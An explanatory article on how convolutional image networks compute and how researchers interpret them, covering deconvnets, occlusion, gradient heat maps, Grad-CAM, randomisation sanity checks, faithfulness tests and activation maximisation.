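# Interpreting convolutional networks through tuning and visualisation

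## What does it mean to call a convolutional network a black box?

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by sliding small grids of numbers over them, layer after layer, until it arrives at a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers choose the number of layers and the size of the grids. The numbers in the grids come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct labels and shifts every number slightly to reduce the error. A large network holds tens of millions of these numbers and nobody chose them individually, which is why people often call such networks black boxes. Researchers have nevertheless claimed for well over a decade that careful tuning and visualisation can show what the parts inside do.

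Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1980, modelled on the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at the end of the 1980s, and from 1996 several American banks used one to read cheques. Convolutional networks took over computer vision after one called AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That year's training set had 1.3 million images in 1000 classes. AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 16.4% of images, against 26.1% for the runner-up (Zeiler and Fergus, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). It had 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Google's InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, followed two years later and has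 become the convolutional network that researchers have studied most closely.

In 2026 convolutional networks are no longer the default choice for computer vision. According to a review, *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), transformers have increasingly replaced them for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep some convolutional filters. A transformer, a design from language processing, lets each part of an image draw on any other part, however distant, whereas a convolutional filter takes in only its own neighbourhood. Convolutional networks are still recommended for devices with limited resources. *DINOv3* (2025), which makes this recommendation, trained a transformer with seven billion parameters and then distilled it by training much smaller networks to reproduce what it does, including some ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. Convolutional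 networks also sometimes outperform transformers. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), which covers detecting changes between remote-sensing images of the same place, a ConvNeXt network did substantially better than the transformers, even those trained on satellite pictures, though this is one task within one framework.

### How the network computes

A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of brightness values, and a colour photograph as three such grids. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It also adds a constant, which the example below leaves out. The example uses a filter of three rows and three columns in which every row is (-1, 0, 1).

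| Each row of the patch | What the patch looks like | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | dark, with a bright right-hand column | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | uniform | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | dark, with a bright left-hand column | -3 | 0 |

The last column shows the output of the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). This output is called the activation. The filter therefore gives a high activation where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, and zero for an even surface or the reverse edge.

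The network then moves the filter by one or more pixels, a distance called the stride, and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. This produces a new grid of activations called a feature map. One filter, applied at every position, makes up one unit. Many authors call a unit a "neuron", and some count each position of the filter as a separate neuron, which is how the count for AlexNet reaches the hundreds of thousands. The units that process the same input in parallel form a layer.

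Between layers there is often a pooling step, which shrinks the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small square and discards its exact position. For example, the network that Zeiler and Fergus built takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each seven pixels square, with a stride of two. Pooling over squares of three by three then leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 activations, or 290,400 numbers. The second layer treats these maps as an image with 96 colours instead of three and runs its own filters over them. Three more convolutional layers follow. The last passes 9,216 numbers to layers without a sliding window, where every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer below. A final function, the softmax, turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

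An activation's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. For a first-layer filter in this network, this is the seven-by-seven pixel patch under the filter. A pooled activation covers a three-by-three block of neighbouring filter positions spaced two pixels apart, so its receptive field is 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels wide. Receptive fields widen further with each layer, so units near the top can react to whole objects.

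### Readable weights, unreadable network

The weights of a first-layer filter apply directly to pixels, so one can display them as a small picture. The filter in the table would appear as a dark column on the left and a bright one on the right, making it easy to see that it detects vertical edges. Zeiler and Fergus note that visualising features this way was common practice, but mostly limited to the first layer.

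The difficulty begins in the second layer. A three-by-three filter there would have 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights in their network, each multiplying the output of another unit. Suppose the filter has a weight of 2 for unit 14 and -1 for unit 57. A reader who does not know what excites those units cannot tell from the weights what the filter detects, and this problem compounds with each layer above.

If a network only multiplied and added, its layers could be multiplied out into one set of weights, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. Those weights would again make a picture of the input. ReLU and max pooling prevent this. Which activations survive them depends on the image, so the combined weights that hold for one photograph fail for the next. Both steps also destroy information. In the example, an even surface and a reversed edge both become zero. High activations are ambiguous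 too, since a patch that is black apart from one pixel of brightness 3 in the right-hand column gives the same 3 as the edge. Someone with the full list of weights can therefore compute the network's output for any image, but would have very little idea what that output will be from reading the list.

### Black box and glass box

In engineering, a black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. A network behind a company's web service fits this definition, because outsiders can send it pictures and receive labels but cannot see its weights. Networks with published weights do not fit it, but they are commonly called black boxes too, because people can see the weights but lack an interpretation of them. *Peering into neural networks*, a 2017 MIT News article about research at the university, calls neural networks black boxes because "even their designers rarely have any idea what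 they're doing".

Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, prefers a different phrase. "I think of it more as a glass box", he says in an interview published as *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026). The weights are in plain view, but "we just don't know what it means yet". The word "yet" assumes that future research will succeed, and whether networks are opaque at all was in dispute in 2026. Still, "glass box" describes the experimenter's position better than "black box" does. An experimenter with the weights can record every activation on any number of images, switch a unit off, and run the same image again to see what changed, none of which is possible with a true black box.

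Fel sets a high bar for understanding a model. He would like to turn its trained weights into a description of the computation compact enough that a researcher could inspect it, criticise it and see why the model predicts what it does. He is less sure how far results carry over from one design to another. When he is optimistic, he compares the work to comparative anatomy, where species differ but structural principles recur, though at other times he feels that each new model means starting again. This uncertainty matters particularly for convolutional networks because so much of the close study has been of AlexNet and InceptionV1, which are old by the standards of the field.

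### What would count as knowing what a part does

The modest version of the claim is that one can describe what excites a unit. The filter in the table is excited by brightness that increases from left to right. A unit high up in the network might be excited by dog faces, and finding that out would already be an achievement, since nobody designed the unit to detect them.

It is harder to determine what a unit contributes to the output than what excites it. A unit may respond to dog faces every time, but the next layer may give its feature map weights close to zero, or a dozen other units may provide the same information. In either case, removing the unit would hardly change the classification. A list of the images that excite the unit would not reveal this. One has to trace its effects forward through the network, for instance by switching it off.

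In the most ambitious sense, understanding a network means being able to predict how it will behave on inputs it has not encountered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network or improving its design. The second half of that definition is much easier to meet, because an engineer can improve a network while understanding only part of it.

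An example that Sharkey and colleagues cite shows how much these versions can differ. Some image classifiers recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose a unit in such a network gives high activations for photographs of fish and for little else in the collection. "Fish" would be a fair summary of the photographs that activate it. But a reader of that summary would also expect a high activation for a fish on a reef, where there are no fingers, and could well be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat every description of a component as a hypothesis until it has made good predictions, and they regret that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

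### The meanings of tuning

"Tuning" is as loose a word as "understanding". It can mean adjusting the network itself, either by training it further or by changing its design. Zeiler and Fergus changed AlexNet's design after examining its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second layer showed artefacts that they traced to the large stride of four pixels. They reduced the filters from 11 pixels square to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2, and the network classified images more accurately.

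A researcher can also tune the procedure that makes the pictures without changing the network. For example, when a computer synthesises an image to excite a chosen unit, the procedure's settings strongly affect whether the result looks like an object or noise.

In neuroscience, "tuning" refers to a measurement, a sense that goes back to recordings from single cells in the visual system. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) inserted fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and shone spots and slits of light on the retina. One cell did not respond to a horizontal slit, but as they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rapidly rose to a maximum. Testing with small spots of light showed why. The cell's receptive field had a narrow upright zone where light excited the cell, with zones on either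 side where light inhibited it. An upright slit fell only on the excitatory zone, while a horizontal slit covered little of that zone and more of the inhibitory ones. Physiologists still test cells in much this way, usually by sweeping bars or striped gratings across the receptive field in different directions, as *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (2014) describes.

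The usual record of such an experiment is a tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against a property of the stimulus. A unit in a network also has tuning curves, which plot its activation instead of a firing rate, and one can calculate the curve by hand for the filter in the table. If the brightness of the patch increases by one step per pixel in a direction at angle θ to the horizontal, the weighted sum is 6 cos θ. The activation is therefore 6 when the brightness increases from left to right, 3 at 60 degrees, and 0 from 90 to 270 degrees.

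Butts and Goldman explain why judging a unit's job by the peak of its tuning curve can mislead. The curve is flat at the peak, so a small change in the stimulus hardly alters the response. Neighbouring stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the steep flanks. For wind-sensing neurons in the cricket, whose curves have the same clipped cosine shape as the filter's, they calculated that the neuron carries most information about winds 67 degrees away from the peak. When they tripled the noise in the responses, the neuron carried most information about winds at the peak. Noise can matter in a trained network too, even though the network normally gives the same activations each time it runs on the same image. Butts and Goldman's definition of noise includes any variation in the stimulus besides the property on the axis, and photographs differ from one another in many such ways. Interpreting a unit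 therefore requires the whole curve, but a picture of the stimulus that the unit responds to most strongly shows only where the curve peaks.

Curves of this kind are at least quick to obtain from a network. Hubel and Wiesel based their findings on forty-five cells, each of which they had to observe for two to nine hours. In that time, an experimenter can present thousands of stimuli to a network and record every unit at once.

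## Which parts of an image does a network respond to?

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network, find the places where the unit's activation is highest, and crop the image to the unit's receptive field at each one. Zeiler and Fergus did this with ImageNet photographs and displayed the nine patches that most strongly activated each unit they examined. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours. In the third layer, some units responded to mesh patterns and others to text. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards.

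The patches are pieces of real photographs, so they contain no artificial features, but the method cannot separate features that occur together. If a unit's nine best patches all show a car wheel on a road, the unit may detect the wheel, but it may equally detect the grey surface under it, the shadow between the two, or the dark arch above. More photographs of cars would not help identify which, because nearly all of them contain all four.

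### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

To find out which structure inside a patch had produced the activation, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network in reverse. Their procedure, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, reuses the weights of the trained network and learns nothing itself. It has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network as usual. At every max-pooling step, store the position of the largest activation in each small square.
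2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its stored position, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify the result, turning negative values into zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form: multiply each value by all the weights of its filter and lay the products over the patch that the filter had covered. Where patches overlap, add the products.
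6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, one layer at a time, down to the pixels.

For example, the edge filter from the previous section has three rows of (-1, 0, 1). An activation of 3 projects back to three rows of (-3, 0, 3), a dark column on the left and a bright one on the right. This shows fairly well what the filter detects, but not necessarily what was in the photograph. The patch with a single bright pixel also gave an activation of 3, so it has the same projection. The photograph affects the backward calculation only through the size of the chosen activation and the stored pooling positions. Those positions differ between photographs, which is why a projection from a high layer resembles a piece of the original image.

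In at least one case, the projections narrowed down which parts of an image a unit responded to. The nine patches that most strongly activated this fifth-layer unit had little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background of each patch rather than the objects in front of it.

### How much did the pictures improve AlexNet?

These pictures led Zeiler and Fergus to redesign AlexNet, cutting the first-layer filters from 11 pixels square to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The artefacts they had seen in the second layer were aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid samples a fine texture too sparsely. If stripes repeat every five pixels, a filter that samples every fourth pixel produces a pattern that repeats every twenty, and the next layer cannot recover the original. A stride of 2 preserves the five-pixel stripes. In the new pictures, the second layer showed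 no aliasing, and the first had more distinct filters and fewer "dead" ones.

The table gives the effect on ImageNet's validation photographs. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which its five best guesses are all wrong. For comparison, the last row shows a narrower relative of AlexNet that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained for *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They used the following year's version of the data and added some extra distortion to the training images.

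| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| The redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The redesigned network with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| The network of Simonyan and colleagues | 39.7% | 17.7% |

The redesign removed 1.6 percentage points of top-5 error. Chance variation between training runs probably does not explain this, since the rebuilt AlexNet came within 0.1 points of its published error rate. It is much less clear how much of the gain came from the visualisation. The redesigned network also had a stride of two in its second layer and full connections in its middle layers, where AlexNet's were sparse because it had been split across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus do not report error rates for each change separately. Halving the first layer's stride also quadruples the number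 of positions at which its filters operate, and an engineer trying out settings might well have found that this helped without seeing any picture. The table has two examples of gains from ordinary adjustments. Adding filters to the middle layers removed another half point, and Simonyan's network, designed without this kind of diagnosis, was 0.4 points better than the rebuilt AlexNet.

Even the diagnosis depended only partly on the deconvnet. First-layer weights can be viewed directly as images, so two of the problems were visible without any projection. The layer had too few filters between the very fine and the very coarse, and a few filters grew during training until they dominated the layer. Zeiler and Fergus dealt with the second problem by capping the magnitude of the filters. Only the aliasing required the deconvnet to detect. The pictures showed the designers which settings to change,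 but the 1.6-point gain reflects all the changes together.

### Covering parts of the image

A projection can be misleading, so Zeiler and Fergus checked theirs by sliding a grey square across a photograph. For each position, they recorded the total activation of one fifth-layer unit and the probability of the correct label. The unit's activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in its projection, which is good evidence that the projection showed the part of the image the unit responded to.

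The same experiment showed that the part of an image that most activates a unit is not always the part the classification depends on. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face reduced both the unit's activation and the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". But in a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct label depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, the most active unit responded to human faces, while the classification depended on a dog.

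Occlusion is useful because it changes the input and measures the result. But the experimenter has to choose the size of the square, and covering one wheel may have little effect if the other is still visible. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoids a fixed square by using optimisation to search for the region whose removal affects the prediction most. A grey square is also an unusual object to find in an image. If the probability falls, the network may have lost evidence for the label, or it may be reacting to the square. Nearly every test of heat maps has the same ambiguity.

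### Heat maps from gradients

Occlusion needs one run of the network for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues obtained a map of the whole image from a single backward pass. Their reasoning starts from a network that only multiplies and adds. Its score for a class would be S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values, and the size of each weight in w would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A real network is not linear, but close to one particular image it behaves almost as if it were. The weights of this local approximation are the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

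w = ∂S/∂I, calculated at the image in question.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* presents heat maps of the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, using the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel. Bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. To test whether the maps located the object, they were used to draw bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained on image labels without any boxes.

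An activation can be sensitive to pixels that contribute nothing to it. With the edge filter, when each row of the patch is (0, 0, 1), the gradient in each row is (-1, 0, 1). Its absolute value is the same in the dark left-hand column as in the bright right-hand one, although the dark column added nothing to the activation. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 0, 1), which leaves only the bright column. Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

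Simonyan and colleagues also proved that the deconvnet performs the same calculation as the gradient except at the ReLU. A later method, Guided Backpropagation, combines the two methods' ReLU rules. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out these rules side by side, and the table applies them to three invented cases. The "forward input" is the number that entered the ReLU when the network ran on the image, and the "backward signal" is the number passed back to the ReLU from the layer above.

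| Forward input | Backward signal | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided Backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| -1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | -6 | -6 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation produces much crisper pictures than the plain gradient because it discards all negative signals. Its serious defect is that it can fail to distinguish between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a dog and a cat and found that the Guided Backpropagation picture for "cat" was almost identical to the one for "dog".

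### Grad-CAM

Their own method gives up fine detail in order to tell the classes apart. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to large structures but the feature maps still preserve a rough layout of the image. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of unit k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and y the score for a class before the softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each unit a weight, the average of the gradient over its feature map:

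α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and removes the negative values:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

If two units have weights of 0.4 and -0.5 for the class "dog", a position where their activations are 5 and 3 has a weighted sum of 2 - 1.5 = 0.5, and the map shows a little heat there. Where the activations are 1 and 4, the sum is -1.6, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the map shows no heat. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and because the maps located objects less well without it.

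For VGG-16, a convolutional network of the same period, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, so each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels when the grid is stretched over the photograph. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier technique that worked only for networks designed to average their last feature maps directly into the class scores. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16's best guess were wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the gradient. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that VGG-16 mislabelled. To restore the detail lost in the coarse grid, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation picture. The product, which they called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

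### What happens when the weights are scrambled

A heat map that highlights the cat looks right to a person who already knows where the cat is. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much heat maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

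The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after the scrambling had erased everything the network had learned. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, and Adebayo and colleagues passed both methods, although Grad-CAM's maps stayed close to the originals in structural similarity, one of the measures used. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after many stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs of the values became random almost at once, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero.

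In a second experiment, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned anything general about what a digit looks like. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the strokes, so an analyst might easily have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

Convolution itself is part of the cause. Adebayo and colleagues examined a network with one three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions overlapping that pixel are active. This pattern is the same throughout an even region but changes along an edge, so outlines appear in the map whatever the weights are. The maps that failed the test closely resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which needs no training. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *A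 Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing random networks mathematically. They showed that both Guided Backpropagation and the deconvnet mostly recover parts of the input image, with the deconvnet relying on the stored pooling positions to do it. The sharp detail in the projections described above therefore comes largely from the photograph, and the occlusion experiment is better evidence of where a unit responds.

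### Replies to the randomisation tests

Several of the replies defend Integrated Gradients. Its values add up to approximately the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) printed this sum under every map in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, their response to an early version of the work. Rescaling the maps for comparison discards the sum. Adebayo and colleagues accept this but argue that it does not change how people perceive the picture. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) traces the failure to the multiplication by the input. A black background stays black in the product whatever the gradient is, so the shape of a digit remains however the network's parameters are scrambled. This explains the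 result but does not make the maps easier to interpret, since a viewer still sees a digit.

Another objection is that if an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both yield maps centred on it, because there is nothing else in the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from the random network's. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both passed this version of the test.

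Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the scoring. They proved that a map of noise gets nearly the best possible result on structural similarity, because two unrelated patterns of noise do not resemble each other. The test therefore favours the gradient for being noisy. They also showed that randomising layers from the top down leaves much unchanged. When they randomised only the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, the maps still correctly showed the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass as irrelevant, since the intact lower layers hardly responded to them and no later layer could change that. When they covered parts of the image in order of importance, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output considerably better than the gradient did.

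These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they do less to show that Guided Backpropagation reveals what a network has learned. The argument about intact lower layers applies to partial scrambling, whereas in the original experiment the maps kept their appearance after every layer had been scrambled. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good method should be sensitive to the weights. A reader still cannot tell from a Guided Backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph whether the network was trained.

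### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations use several tests instead of one. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 heat-map methods to eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had traced the outline of the object. Only one of the networks, ResNet-50, was a standard convolutional network. The hottest point of its Grad-CAM maps fell inside a box around the object 98% of the time, but the boxes are so large that a random point falls inside about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM put only 58% of its heat inside the traced outline, which was still the joint best result on ResNet-50. The plain gradient put 44% there, and a random map 18%.

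Heat outside the object can be accurate, because a network may use the grass to recognise a cow. Maps should therefore be judged on faithfulness, meaning whether they mark what the network relied on, but the usual measures of faithfulness disagree. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods with a standard measure that alters sets of pixels and correlates the heat on them with the change in the output. All 13 scored close to zero, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers used only the default settings, which alter 224 of the 50,176 pixels at a time, and so small a change may seldom affect the output enough to measure.

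A deletion test erases the image piece by piece, starting with the regions the map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the probability of the label should fall quickly. An insertion test restores the pieces to a blank image in the same order. On 200 images of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found that Grad-CAM did better in both tests than Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps closely followed the fingers. The network apparently used the whole hand, so the tidier maps were less accurate. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small convolutional network for diagnosing diseased leaves, also favoured Grad-CAM over Grad-CAM++. Its Grad-CAM maps turned into a uniform haze when the network's top layers were given random weights.

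The outcome of a deletion test depends on what replaces the erased pixels, the same problem as with the grey square. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a classifier of breast scans. When they painted the erased patches an extreme black, erasing in random order scored 0.355 (lower is better) and the heat-map methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps seemed almost worthless. When they instead excluded the patches from the calculation, random order scored 0.512 and the best two methods, one of them Grad-CAM, scored 0.336. The black patches had hidden how informative the maps were. They could exclude patches because the classifier was a transformer, which can skip them. A convolutional filter has to multiply its weights by something at every position, so tests on convolutional networks have no equally clean way to remove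 part of an image.

On this evidence, Grad-CAM is a fast and usable guide to roughly which parts of an image a convolutional network relied on, but no current test justifies reading fine detail into its maps. Nishankar and colleagues produced a Grad-CAM map in about 27 milliseconds, while an occlusion map took 11 seconds.

### What a location leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful heat map might not help its reader much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares heat-map methods by how useful they are in practice and reports that none of them improved on the baseline on ImageNet. A method's faithfulness scores were also a poor predictor of its usefulness. The maps did help on two other datasets. One difference was that the regions highlighted for the two classes being compared looked more alike on ImageNet. If a map highlights the head for each of two dog breeds, it shows the right location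 but not what about the head distinguishes the breeds.

Gradients and Grad-CAM work for any activation as well as for a class score, so one can also make a heat map for a single unit, such as one whose best patches show wheels on roads. If the heat falls on the wheel, the unit is not responding to the road, at least in that photograph. But it may be responding to circles, to spokes, to black rubber against bright metal, or only to wheels. It may also respond to something quite different in photographs for which nobody has made a heat map. Fong groups heat maps with methods that describe how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, and treats the study of its internal units as a separate task. To find out which feature the unit responds to, one needs images in which circles, spokes and rubber appear separately. These can be drawn by hand or synthesised by a computer to excite the unit.

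## How are pictures of a unit's preferred input made, and what does tuning them do?

Unlike training, which changes a network's weights, activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the image until a chosen unit gives a high activation. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and many researchers now call the resulting picture a feature visualisation.

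A synthesised image can separate features that occur together in photographs, such as a lawn mower and the grass under it. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) synthesised an image for the class "lawn mower", and it contained grass. They argued that such a result makes one more confident that the network has learned to use the grass. The strength of this evidence depends on the method used to make the image.

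### Changing the image step by step

Let x be the pixel values of an image, f(x) the activation to maximise and R(x) a penalty on images that the researcher considers unnatural. The aim is to find the image with the highest value of f(x) − R(x). A computer approaches it by gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and calculate f(x).
3. Work backwards through the network to the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the activation.
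4. Change all the pixels a little: x ← x + ε₁ ∂f/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation stops rising or the computer has taken a fixed number of steps.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, gives this update rule. The penalty is one kind of regulariser, a term for anything that keeps the image from turning into noise.

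Erhan and colleagues used a constraint instead of a penalty, rescaling the image after every step so that its overall magnitude matched the average for the training images. For a first-layer unit, this recovers the unit's filter, because a weighted sum is largest when the pixels are proportional to the weights. They tested the method on two types of non-convolutional network, using handwritten digits and patches of natural images 12 pixels square. They started from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. With patches 20 pixels square, the results no longer agreed. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet network in 2013.

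### What to maximise

The researcher also has to decide what f(x) is. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the main options.

| Target | f(x) |
|---|---|
| One unit at one position | The activation there |
| One unit at all positions | The sum of the activations in its feature map |
| A whole layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in the layer |
| A class | Its score before the softmax, or its probability after the softmax |

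Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures of InceptionV1 by maximising the sum of one unit's activations over all positions. Each copy of a pattern adds to this sum, which helps to explain why such pictures often repeat the same pattern.

Google's DeepDream, which made the technique famous in 2015, maximises the squared activations of a whole layer, usually starting from a photograph instead of noise. The derivative of a squared activation is twice the activation, so the units that already respond most strongly have the most influence on the next step. If a cloud faintly activates a unit that responds to dog faces, the cloud gradually turns into dog faces. This is a good way to see what a layer detects in a particular photograph, but it does not isolate any single unit.

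A picture of a class can be made by maximising either the class's score or its probability, and both have drawbacks. Suppose a network has three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 1. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 58%. If a change to the image lowers the other two scores to −3, the probability rises to 99%, although the first class's score has not changed. An image that maximises the probability may therefore mostly show the absence of other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from the scores, though they suspect this may simply be because the softmax is difficult to optimise through. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. They prefer the probability because a picture made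 from the score need not show what is particular to hartebeests.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose a unit's activation f depends on only two pixels, a and b, and equals 3a + 4b. Without a penalty, gradient ascent never finishes, because brighter pixels always give a higher activation. With the penalty R = 0.5(a² + b²), the gradient of f − R is (3 − a, 4 − b), which is zero at (3, 4). Starting from a black image and moving by half the gradient each time, gradient ascent reaches (1.5, 2), then (2.25, 3), then (2.625, 3.5), and so on towards (3, 4). The picture at (3, 4) is faithful, since its pixel values are in the same proportion as the unit's weights.

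A researcher who expects neighbouring pixels to be similar might add a smoothness penalty, (a − b)². The two components of the gradient become 3 − a − 2(a − b) and 4 − b + 2(a − b), and both are zero at (3.4, 3.6). The table also shows what happens when this penalty is multiplied by ten.

| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Best image (a, b) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 25 |
| 1 | (3.4, 3.6) | 24.6 |
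| 10 | (3.49, 3.51) | 24.5 |

The unit is the same in every row and gives b a third more weight than a, but the picture changes from a clear contrast to an almost even grey. The picture therefore depends on both the unit and the researcher's choice of penalty. The last row could lead a reader to think that the unit responds to overall brightness. The activation differs by only 2% across the rows, so it is little help in choosing between them.

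### Why the picture turns into noise without a regulariser

Real images have far more pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, which contain 154,587 values each. If the gradient for each value averages 0.01 in size, and each value moves by just 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the total rise is about 15. These changes need not form any shape. Training adjusted the network's responses to photographs only, and f(x) has no term that favours images resembling photographs.

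When the same procedure starts from a photograph instead of noise, it produces adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people hardly notice but the network gives the wrong label. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich".

This explains why there are no recognisable objects, but not why the noise is so fine-grained. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to strides and pooling. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between them under only one. The gradient then tends to alternate between larger and smaller values, and repeated steps along it produce a checkerboard pattern in the image.

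Yosinski and colleagues suggested another cause. In the first layers of four networks, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both probably needs larger weights for the fine filters. Those weights also multiply the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, so fine detail grows faster than coarse detail. They call this explanation tentative, and it is compatible with the first.

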